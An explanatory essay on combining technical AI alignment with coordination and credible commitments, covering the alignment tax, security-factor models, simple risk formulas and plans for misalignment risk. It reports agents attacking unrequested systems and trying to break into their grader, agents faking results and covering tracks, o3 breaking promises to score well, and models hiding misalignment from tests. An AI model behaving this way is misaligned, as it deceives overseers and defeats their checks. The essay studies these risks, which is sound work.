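# Combining technical AI alignment with better coordination and credible commitments

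## Technical and institutional measures against AI catastrophe

Measures against catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are broadly either technical or institutional. With technical measures, developers train an AI system to behave in certain ways, test it, and study its inner workings. Institutional measures, such as agreements, laws, inspections and binding promises, act on the people and organisations that build and use AI. Both draw on limited money, talent and political attention, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to consider how they affect each other. Better techniques might make an agreement between companies easier to reach, or persuade everyone that no agreement is necessary. An agreement might allow more time for technical work, or cut researchers off from the models they most need to study.

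### What could go wrong

In this field, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of whole societies, such as very large numbers of deaths or a lasting loss of people's ability to decide their own future. Much of the discussion concerns loss of control, a term *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses for situations in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systems might actively undermine the controls on them, or people might gradually hand over control. The first possibility arises from misalignment, a tendency of a system to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

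An AI system can become misaligned without anyone giving it a bad aim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place without collecting it. The agent had learned a rule that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. In another experiment, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them that it was right but did not make it right more often. Such a failure is harmless in a coin-collecting game, but the danger grows with a system's capabilities and the access its owners give it. An agent with access to cloud servers, for example, has ways of copying itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

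Large-scale misuse can happen without such a failure, when a person asks for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and the system provides it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues) reports that AI models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical abilities that could be misused, and that determined users can still get around developers' safeguards. One competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems. A developer's precautions also cover only its own products. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and their users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

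Harm can also come from interactions between AI systems, even if each one behaves well alone. A self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave somewhat differently from people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

The categories overlap in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a 2026 incident involving Anthropic's rival OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He writes that a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading its performance. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned,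 could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence for the misalignment, but the timetable is Amodei's extrapolation.

### Technical alignment

Technical alignment is work on an AI system itself to make it do what its developers and users intend. When the two disagree, as when a user wants a weapon, the developer's intention has to prevail, so the work includes teaching systems to refuse. Older definitions refer to a system's goals and values. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that current research in practice aims at behaviour, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. It also covers three techniques that illustrate the range of this work.

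Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, looking for patterns that correspond to concepts such as deception. They hope to catch a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. Behavioral tests may miss such a system because models can now often tell when they are being tested. Some leading developers use interpretability methods alongside their other checks, though it remains unclear how often these methods work better than simpler ones.

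Scalable oversight aims to help people judge work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to check. Researchers give a weaker but more trusted overseer more computing power, or have two strong systems debate in front of a judge. The open problem is that the overseers are increasingly AI systems too, and nobody has verified their alignment.

Machine unlearning suppresses particular knowledge in a trained model, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens, so that the model is less helpful to malicious users. It also removes some legitimate uses. Several hundred steps of further training by an attacker undo the suppression, even in versions designed to resist tampering. Removing the dangerous text from the data before training has a more lasting effect. In one experiment, it made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material.

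These weaknesses need more research, but they do not explain most of what has gone wrong so far. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them.

### Coordination and commitment

Coordination means that several actors adjust what they do to one another, whether through agreement, law, shared standards or habit. Drivers coordinate by keeping to the same side of the road without promising each other anything. The rule needs little policing because drivers who break it endanger themselves. Rival companies can coordinate similarly. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information and standards.

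A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes an actor for breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. For example, someone who wants to stop smoking might hand a friend 500 dollars to give away at the first cigarette, and a saver might put money into an account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. Both bind their own future behavior without needing anyone else to change theirs.

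So people can coordinate without binding themselves, and one actor can bind itself without coordinating. The two come together when cheating pays. Suppose two fishing crews agree to leave a depleted bay alone for a year. Each would gain by slipping out at night, and each knows that the other would too, so the agreement is worth little on its own. If both crews lodge a large deposit with the harbour master and lose it when caught, each has made a credible commitment: a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep, because breaking it would not pay or could not be done. (The drivers' habit needs no deposit, since keeping to it already pays.)

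AI development contains both kinds of situation. Sharing a method for filtering weapons recipes out of training data is like keeping to one side of the road, since no developer gains from having the recipes in its model. Holding back a powerful new model is like staying out of the bay. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on the subject, says that each week a company waits, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and best researchers, so none wants to slow down first even if all agree that a slowdown would be safer.

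A company can make safety commitments without waiting for its rivals. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, whether or not other companies did the same. These evaluators make it harder for the company to break its other safety promises unnoticed. But the commitment is only partly binding, because a company that lets assessors in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

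### The alignment tax

A company that wants to avoid disaster may still skimp on safety, and much of the reason is what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial and Dakara stress that this cost includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. With no tax, an aligned system is as good as an unaligned one and costs no more, so there is no reason to build the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

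Suppose Firm A can finish a new model in 20 weeks if it skips careful safety work and in 24 if it does that work, so its tax is four weeks. Firm B skips the work and will finish in week 22. If A does the safety work, it will finish two weeks after B instead of two weeks before.

| | A finishes | B finishes | Who has done the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | week 20 | week 22 | neither |
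| Only A pays | week 24 | week 22 | A |
| Only A pays, tax cut to one week | week 21 | week 22 | A |
| Both pay the full tax | week 24 | week 26 | both |

The last two rows correspond to the two responses that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes. One is to reduce the tax through technical work, either by making existing methods of building AI easier to align or by speeding up the methods that are already easy to align. The other is to get developers to accept the tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* explains that this can mean persuading a single company or helping a whole group to coordinate. In the example, either response lets A do the safety work and keep its lead, but reducing the tax does not by itself make B careful, because B is already behind and would still lose a week by doing the safety work. Without some rule or agreement, technical work is likely to get every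 developer to do the safety work only when the tax is close to zero.

Real taxes can be this large. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first large stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

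### Carlsmith's three security factors

The alignment tax concerns a developer's choice about one system. The third essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* offers a simple model for the wider question of what a society needs to get through the development of very powerful AI. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic and, as he notes in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, speaks only for himself.

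Picture the power of AI systems as a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that decide whether this succeeds:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It extends the safety range and makes staying within it cheaper.
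- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in development would be. It locates the frontier and the edge of the range.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it.

He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave whose walls have patches of toxic slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is the lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is the torch that shows where it is, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the path is clear. Suppose a company's best system is at 60 on a capability scale, it can safely go up to 70, and its next training run would reach 80. Safety progress could raise the safe limit past 80, or capability restraint could keep the company at 70. But if its risk evaluations wrongly put the limit at 85, even a cautious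 company will go ahead, believing the run is safe.

The factors do not line up exactly with the split between technical and institutional measures. Safety progress is mostly technical, though Carlsmith also counts measures that harden the rest of the world against rogue AI. Capability restraint is mostly institutional, but it includes caution by a single company that has no agreement with others. Risk evaluation is both, since designing a test of hacking ability is a technical job, while deciding who runs the test, who sees the result and who must act on it is an institutional one. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) names much the same ingredients, with control of a model depending on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. Both men work at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker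 support than agreement between unconnected writers would be.

Carlsmith also separates what people can change from what they cannot. The difficulty of alignment, which he calls the problem profile, is a fact of nature, but people can improve their civilisation's competence, meaning the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid failure. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the chance of facing each profile multiplied by the chance of coping with it, summed over all profiles. As an invented example, if the problem is easy with probability 0.5, middling with 0.3 and very hard with 0.2, and the chances of coping are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively, the total is 0.475 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.675. Raising the middle chance of coping from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.06, while the same improvement on the very hard problem adds 0.04. For this reason, Carlsmith recommends improving competence where it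 does the most good over trying to guarantee safety in the worst case, although he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard.

He counts two outcomes as avoiding failure. "Victory" means keeping control and gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). "Costly non-failure" means keeping control but giving up some of those benefits. By this definition, a society that never solved alignment but held back would still have avoided failure.

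Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves a lot out. Capability has many dimensions, and risk rises gradually, with no single threshold. Other actors complicate it further, since one developer may be careful and well informed while another is not, and each may take larger risks for fear that the other will pull ahead.

By late 2026, AI development is speeding up because AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents contribute about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. This faster pace leaves less time for both safety research and negotiation. The heads of leading companies have publicly asked for a slower pace, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slowdown within nine hours on a Saturday in September.

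## What it means for the two to complement each other

Advice to pursue technical alignment and coordination together can rest on any of three claims: that both are necessary, that either would be sufficient, or that progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable. People often confuse these claims because all three support the same advice. When money is limited, it can make sense to fund the more promising approach if either would be sufficient, but neglecting the weaker one leads to failure if both are necessary.

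### Necessary, sufficient or mutually useful

In one debate on an online forum, a participant argued that people must both solve the technical problem, so that AI systems do what their makers intend, and settle who benefits, because perfectly controllable AI could still push most people out of economic and political life. Another replied that either a technical solution or competent global governance would mostly suffice. Governments that could cooperate so well would simply agree not to build AI more capable than people, and would stop anyone who tried. Researchers with a complete technical solution would probably aim it at the good of humanity, leaving little need for governance. An objector called this quite a gamble, since it relies on whoever is in control to turn down almost unlimited power.

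The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The participant who thought either one would be enough meant a complete solution, did not think the world was on track for either, and recommended working as hard as possible on both. Another expected only patchy versions of each and concluded that the world could not risk failing at either. Someone can consistently think that complete success at one would be enough and that people will have to combine the partial successes they can realistically hope for.

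Technical alignment and coordination complement each other if progress on one makes further progress on the other more valuable, but this doesn't settle how much of either would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author take this view in a roadmap for a responsible company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months, which *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They would have the company use its AI systems partly to buy time, for example by developing better ways to verify international agreements and by demonstrating dangers to governments. Even if the company has an alignment method that works, the alignment tax may stay too high for rivals to accept, and the company would then have to outrun them, sabotage them or get a rule that binds everyone. On this view, technical work makes agreements easier to reach, and agreements determine whether a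 technique with a high alignment tax is of any use.

Two measures are complements if having more of one raises the value of adding the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Printers and ink are complements, while a bus and a train on the same route are substitutes. Whether alignment and coordination are complements or substitutes depends partly on whether the world needs both. Suppose, for illustration, that each succeeds independently with probability 0.5, and that some project would raise the probability for alignment to 0.7. If both are necessary for a good outcome, the project raises the chance of one from 0.25 to 0.35. If either is sufficient, the project raises it from 0.75 to 0.85, which is the same gain of 0.10.

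If the chance of successful coordination is instead 0.8, the same project adds 0.16 when both are necessary (from 0.40 to 0.56) but only 0.04 when either is sufficient (from 0.90 to 0.94). Anyone who believes that either alignment or coordination would suffice should therefore expect the two to be substitutes. Such a person can still want both as insurance, but success in one makes the other less urgent.

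### The three pillars

The three pillars model allows for both patterns. Its pillars are technical alignment research, cautious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the developers who might deploy a dangerous system. (Carlsmith's capability restraint covers much of the last two.) The world needs 100 points in total, which could be split, for example, as 33, 33 and 34, or as 90 from research and 5 from each of the others. Success on one pillar can thus partly replace success on another, but not entirely, because even a cheap and simple alignment method does nothing until the leading developers adopt it.

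Two of the model's imagined failures show what happens when a pillar is missing. In one, a company has a strong alignment team and a careful chief executive, but he hears a false report that a rival is about to release a powerful system. He reasons that his own system is more likely to turn out well than the rival's, so he releases it before it is ready. In the other, a single government shuts down every competing project and holds back for a decade, but it still cannot tell whether a system is aligned. Under public pressure, the head of its laboratory eventually persuades himself that its system is aligned.

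Because success depends on reaching a total, the same measures can be complements in one situation and substitutes in another. Suppose the world has 60 points. A research programme worth 20 points would not avert disaster alone, and neither would a treaty worth 20, but together they would. If the world already has 80 points, either one is enough, and adding the other doesn't change the outcome.

The points are a rough measure, since one advance can help with both research and cautious deployment. If researchers learned to read an AI system's thoughts reliably, they would score highly on research and also make cautious deployment easy, because anyone could see whether a system was aligned. The target of 100 isn't fixed either. The model assumes that deploying one unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) would almost certainly kill everyone.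 Some readers expected people to keep the first generation or two under control, and objected that those weaker systems could change the target by helping with research or by doing damage.

### A worked example

A small formula shows more exactly when alignment progress and time need each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

Suppose that in any short period researchers have the same chance of finding a workable alignment method. Let q be their rate of progress, so that q = 0.1 per year means the search takes ten years on average. Let t be the number of years before someone builds a system too dangerous to get wrong. The chance that researchers find the method in time is 1 − e^(−qt), where e is about 2.718. If a share a of developers then adopt it, and safety rises in proportion, the chance of safety is:

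a(1 − e^(−qt))

Technical work raises q. Coordination can raise t by slowing development, and a by getting developers to use what the researchers find. The product qt is the time available divided by the average time the search takes. The table shows the chance of safety when every developer adopts the method (a = 1).

| | Start | Double q | Double t | Double both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time for a hard problem (q = 0.1, t = 1) | 9.5% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 33.0% |
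| Ample time for an easier one (q = 1, t = 2) | 86.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.97% |

In the hard case, doubling either the rate of progress or the time adds 8.6 percentage points, and doubling both adds 23.5, more than the 17.2 points from adding the separate gains. In the easier case, doubling either one adds 11.7 points and doubling both adds 13.5, so after the first doubling, the second adds only 1.8 points.

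Faster research changes the value of an extra month in two ways. It raises the value because researchers get more done in that month, and lowers it because they are more likely to have finished already. The marginal value of time is a·q·e^(−qt), and its derivative with respect to q is a·e^(−qt)·(1 − qt), which is positive when qt is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. Alignment progress and time are therefore complements when the world has less time than the search takes on average, and substitutes when it has more. The complementarity is stronger when the problem is harder relative to the time available. The boundary at qt = 1 applies to small changes. For doublings, which can carry qt past 1, the boundary is lower, at about 0.48.

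Raising adoption (a), by contrast, always adds more when q or t is higher, so it complements both. Raising it from half of developers to all of them adds only 4.8 points in the hard case, where there is probably no method to adopt, and 43.2 points in the easier one. Once research is going well, a pause becomes less valuable, but a law that makes every developer use the results becomes more valuable.

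### What the formula leaves out

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, treats the productivity of safety research, q, as its central unknown because nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the danger.

q is also unlikely to stay constant. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models it as depending on how capable the available AI is, because stronger models change how productive safety research is, and on the share of resources that developers give to safety, with diminishing returns. Under its assumptions, quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, and by the same formula doubling it makes learning about 1.2 times as fast. If that is roughly right, doubling q takes far more than doubling the safety budget, and extra time looks better by comparison. In that model, safety research also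 continues during a pause in capabilities.

Safety probably also improves gradually, not through a single discovery. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar exponential curve to the hazard, the monthly chance of catastrophe at a given moment. Each unit of accumulated safety knowledge divides the hazard by e. With the paper's assumed figures, a year of research adds 1.03 units, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Two years of research cut it to about 13%.

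The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of losing control as its worked example for a full-speed takeoff, the period in which AI quickly surpasses human abilities. That chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, since 1 − e^(−1.39) is 0.75. Thirty-six per cent of that hazard is 0.50, which corresponds to a 39% chance. One extra year of research before the takeoff would therefore roughly halve the risk, if the 75% and 36% figures were both right and nothing went wrong during that year.

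The simple formula ignores the chance that something could go wrong in that year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a model of a given capability, which grows the longer people use it, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down postpones the danger of stronger models and gives researchers more time to reduce it, but it also leaves everyone exposed to existing models for longer.

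The treatment of adoption is also optimistic. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, safety does not rise in proportion to the share of developers who are careful. If five developers each independently adopt the method with probability 0.9, the chance that all five adopt it is only 59%. The three quantities also affect one another. For instance, a cheaper method raises adoption, while developers who feel safer may speed up and shorten the time.

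### Greenblatt's plans

Those quantities tend to move together, because a government or company that cares enough to gain time will usually spend more on safety too. Greenblatt (2025) builds the scenarios in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* around this link, ranking them by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. Each level of will allows a certain lead time, which developers can use for safety work.

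| Plan | Who has the will | Lead time | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
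| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting useful research out of AI systems with limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Very little, so the priority is to build political will |

A handoff is the point when people leave AI systems to develop their own successors and make the strategic decisions. In Plan A, people can delay the handoff until they have good evidence that the systems are trustworthy. In Plans C and D, they have to hand off quickly, and the outcome depends on whether a few months of work made the systems trustworthy enough.

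Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his own judgments, but the gap shows how much he thinks political will matters. In the worked example, no time means no chance of safety, but Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover even with almost no effort. That makes sense if the problem might turn out to be easy.

Although Plan A is much safer, he concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies therefore matter a great deal. He weighs how likely each situation is against how much risk remains in it. But Plan C is still dangerous. The later roadmap, which assumes a lead of up to a year and leaders willing to sacrifice a lot for safety, calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome.

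The plan letters could be confused with *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario from 2026. Greenblatt co-wrote that scenario, but it is a separate document with its own set of plans.

The time available also affects which techniques researchers choose. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes that developers audit a model repeatedly during training. When they find signs of misalignment, they look quickly for an approximate cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again. The post recommends a quick method because competition and weak regulation mean developers cannot count on having years for alignment work.

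Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts that quick methods can be enough. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he argues that a system clever enough to know it is misaligned could hide this until hiding no longer mattered, so developers cannot simply test, fix and move on. He also expects them to have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, which he thinks will probably take more than a year in total. He suspects that even a decade would be too short with only human researchers. But if people could build trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability in that decade, vast numbers of them working at high speed might finish in a few years. In the worked example, a long enough t would raise q.

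### When one plan hurts another

Even if alignment and coordination are complements, particular steps towards one can damage the other. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in autumn 2026 against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want companies to stop building superintelligence even if their rivals carry on, and want worried employees to quit. Alexander supports working for a global pause, which he agrees would be the best outcome. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of the world's chance of survival comes from careful companies doing alignment work during a race. He argues that this fallback gets worse if the people most worried about the danger have all left.

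Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that Alexander's point holds if everyone follows the strategy fully, but denies that it holds for the next resignation, which might raise enough alarm to help both the pause and the fallback. His distinction seems right, and the answer then depends on numbers that neither of them has, such as how much a departing safety researcher would have achieved by staying.

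The larger disagreement is about how long alignment takes. Alexander gives a really good version of the fallback a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, another critic, found it wild to expect a solution with a lead of 6 to 12 months. In the formula, a 90% chance with nine months and full adoption implies a q of about 3.1 a year, so researchers would need about four months on average. If they needed ten years on average, nine months would give a chance of about 7%.

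Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is closer to Habryka. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and that none of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie to get high scores can be relied on yet. He would probably slow AI development now, until developers and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow it later, when it matters most.

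### Breadth-first plans

Because people disagree so much about q, a plan that works for only one value is fragile. Michael Dickens makes a general argument of this kind in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026). He calls a plan depth-first if it is a chain of steps that each need some condition to hold, so that the whole plan fails if any one condition fails.

His example is the plan for Google DeepMind that Shah and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. He considered it the best of any leading company's when he first drafted the argument in 2025. He finds eight conditions in it and says there are more:

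- Capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without sudden jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out protections.
- Someone can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
- Google can align the AI systems that will help with alignment research, or spot their misalignment easily, or manage without aligning them.
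- Google will spend enough computing power on alignment research when other uses pay better.
- An AI system able to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's survival.
- AI short of superintelligence can solve the problem in principle.

If each condition held with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. At 0.8 each, all eight would hold 17% of the time. The conditions are surely not independent, since a sudden jump in capabilities would also leave too little time for protections. Because failures cluster in this way, all eight conditions are somewhat more likely to hold together than these percentages imply.

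Two of the conditions, enough time and enough computing power for safety, are more institutional than technical. An agreement to slow down could help provide the time, and outside rules or inspections could help ensure that a company gives safety the computing power it promised. A plan that looks purely technical can therefore depend on coordination that it doesn't include.

Dickens wants plans in which several actions rest on different conditions, so that if one fails, another may still work. If three actions each rest on an independent condition with a 0.6 probability of holding, the chance that at least one works is 93.6%. Correlation between the conditions would lower that chance, because a single surprise could defeat all three actions. Interference between the actions would also lower it, and Alexander complains that one branch of SURA can undermine another.

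Google's plan already has some breadth because it includes safeguards in case training fails to align a model. The broadest plan Dickens knows of, by the researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, describes four possible futures and a way to reach a good outcome in each. Barnett and Scher favor a coordinated halt to dangerous development, which by his reading depends on the fewest conditions. As he admits, though, the chance that all the conditions hold matters more than how many there are. A halt that depended on a single condition with a 20% chance of holding would be less likely to succeed than the eight-step chain with a 90% chance at each step.

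He asks AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. He also wants governments to require plans for a list of possible futures, including different plans for fast and slow takeoffs.

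## Whether alignment techniques could be enough alone

Some people who work on AI safety think the technical alignment problem may be the only one that has to be solved in advance. In their plan, a leading company builds a system that is aligned well enough and uses it to protect everyone, for example by fixing security holes and preparing defences against engineered diseases. An agreement between developers beforehand would give the company more time, but the plan doesn't depend on one.

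Defenders of relying on alignment techniques alone argue that avoiding the technical problem would take a worldwide agreement never to build AI systems much more capable than people, and hostile governments would have to keep that agreement forever. They find it easier to imagine one company solving the problem. They add that who wins a race hardly matters if every entrant would build a dangerous system. They also argue that a trustworthy system of this kind could help people reach agreements they had failed to reach on their own.

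For this to work without prior coordination, four things have to be true:

- The company's techniques work on systems much more capable than today's, and the company can tell that they have worked.
- The people who control the system use it to protect everyone.
- The protection holds once other people have powerful systems too, and those systems do no great harm between them.
- "Aligned" means something definite enough for the company to aim at and achieve.

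### Techniques that fail together

Developers don't expect any one technique to be perfect, so they combine several so that each can catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether the techniques fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with a calculation. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail together one time in ten, as often as a single technique would.

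Even a small chance of a shared weakness can make total failure much more likely. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that would defeat all ten techniques, the chance of total failure is at least 1%. That is a hundred million times higher than if the techniques failed independently, and adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would not bring it below 1%.

Dung and Mai took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and reasoned through each pairing. One of the conditions is that developers won't pay the alignment tax. The others concern the technology:

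- Capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond the human level.
- A system starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be nearly as hard as doing it.
- A system draws the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaves differently in new situations.

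The techniques fell into rough groups:

| Technique | Alignment tax | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings of answers; training on another AI's ratings; using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system | Low | Almost all of the technical conditions, and largely the same ones |
| Debate between two AI systems | Moderate | Collusion, work that is hard to judge, wrong lessons from training |
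| Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Moderate | Early pretence, wrong lessons from training |
| "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own; building up a system from small tasks that a person has divided up | High | Few apart from cost |

The techniques that need few extra resources overlap because developers add them all to the same kind of model at the same late stage, and because each relies on a person or an AI judging answers correctly. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. A debate might expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering doesn't rely on debaters, who might collude. Dung and Mai want far more research on combining the two, though nobody has shown that debate works in a leading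 model.

Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory and includes no experiments. It also leaves out monitoring, testing and governance, which may fail in different circumstances from alignment techniques and so add protection. A bigger problem for a purely technical plan is that the approaches with the fewest weaknesses have the highest alignment tax. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will accept it. They suggest publicly funded projects and political action to make developers more willing to do so.

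Experiments from 2026 point to a more specific shared weakness. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt and the model comes to favor whatever scores well. A model may learn to do the task or to work out what the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

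A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used. But safety training may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly guesses what the safety grader rewards gets full marks, which leaves the training nothing to correct.

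The same tendency that can undermine training also makes tests less informative. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and has a test that 95% of aligned models pass. If only 10% of misaligned models pass, a pass raises the developer's confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to about 90%. If the misaligned models are good at guessing what testers want and 90% of them pass, a pass raises it only to about 51%.

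In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which alarmed Amodei, to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. By May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

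A defender of the plan can accept all this and reply that it shows only that the technical problem is hard, not that a solution would be insufficient. This is fair, but it changes the plan, because a company that can't tell whether its system is aligned needs more time or outside checks on its work, and it may not be able to get enough of either by itself.

### Whom an aligned system serves

If alignment techniques work, what an aligned system does will still depend on the people who control it. The AI researcher Stephen Casper compares this with nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities, depending on what its users want. The remaining dangers of nuclear technology are mostly institutional.

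Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment involves a trade-off. It lowers the risk that AI takes over but may raise the risk that a person or government uses AI to take over. People would find it very hard to carry out a long plan for seizing power with an AI system that didn't reliably follow their instructions, and alignment removes that obstacle.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment". If a system were aligned with everyone whose interests count, nobody would be left outside for it to harm. In practice, though, anyone who can retrain a model can change whose wishes it follows, using the same techniques that aligned it. The company's staff could do this, as could a government that took over the company or a thief who copied the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the CIA, the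 NSA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe security breaches despite heavy spending on security.

They judge techniques by whether they give people finer control:

- Training on feedback makes models more helpful and more honest, including to people with bad aims. Training models to refuse harmful requests only partly offsets this.
- Representation engineering lets whoever has access to a model's internals adjust its behavior in any direction, towards honesty or away from it.
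- Corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system's goals, also lets them give it worse ones.
- Robustness research, which aims to keep behavior stable under unusual or hostile inputs, has no such direct route to misuse. But if developers chose the goals badly, a very robust system would be hard to put right.

A system could be built to refuse any attempt to seize power, whoever made it. It would then sometimes have to resist its own developers, who could not easily correct it if they had made a mistake. Developers want a system that accepts every correction and resists every misuse, but these aims conflict unless the system can tell correction from misuse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a similar game-theory result that if an AI cannot distinguish honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest users also helps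 the malicious ones.

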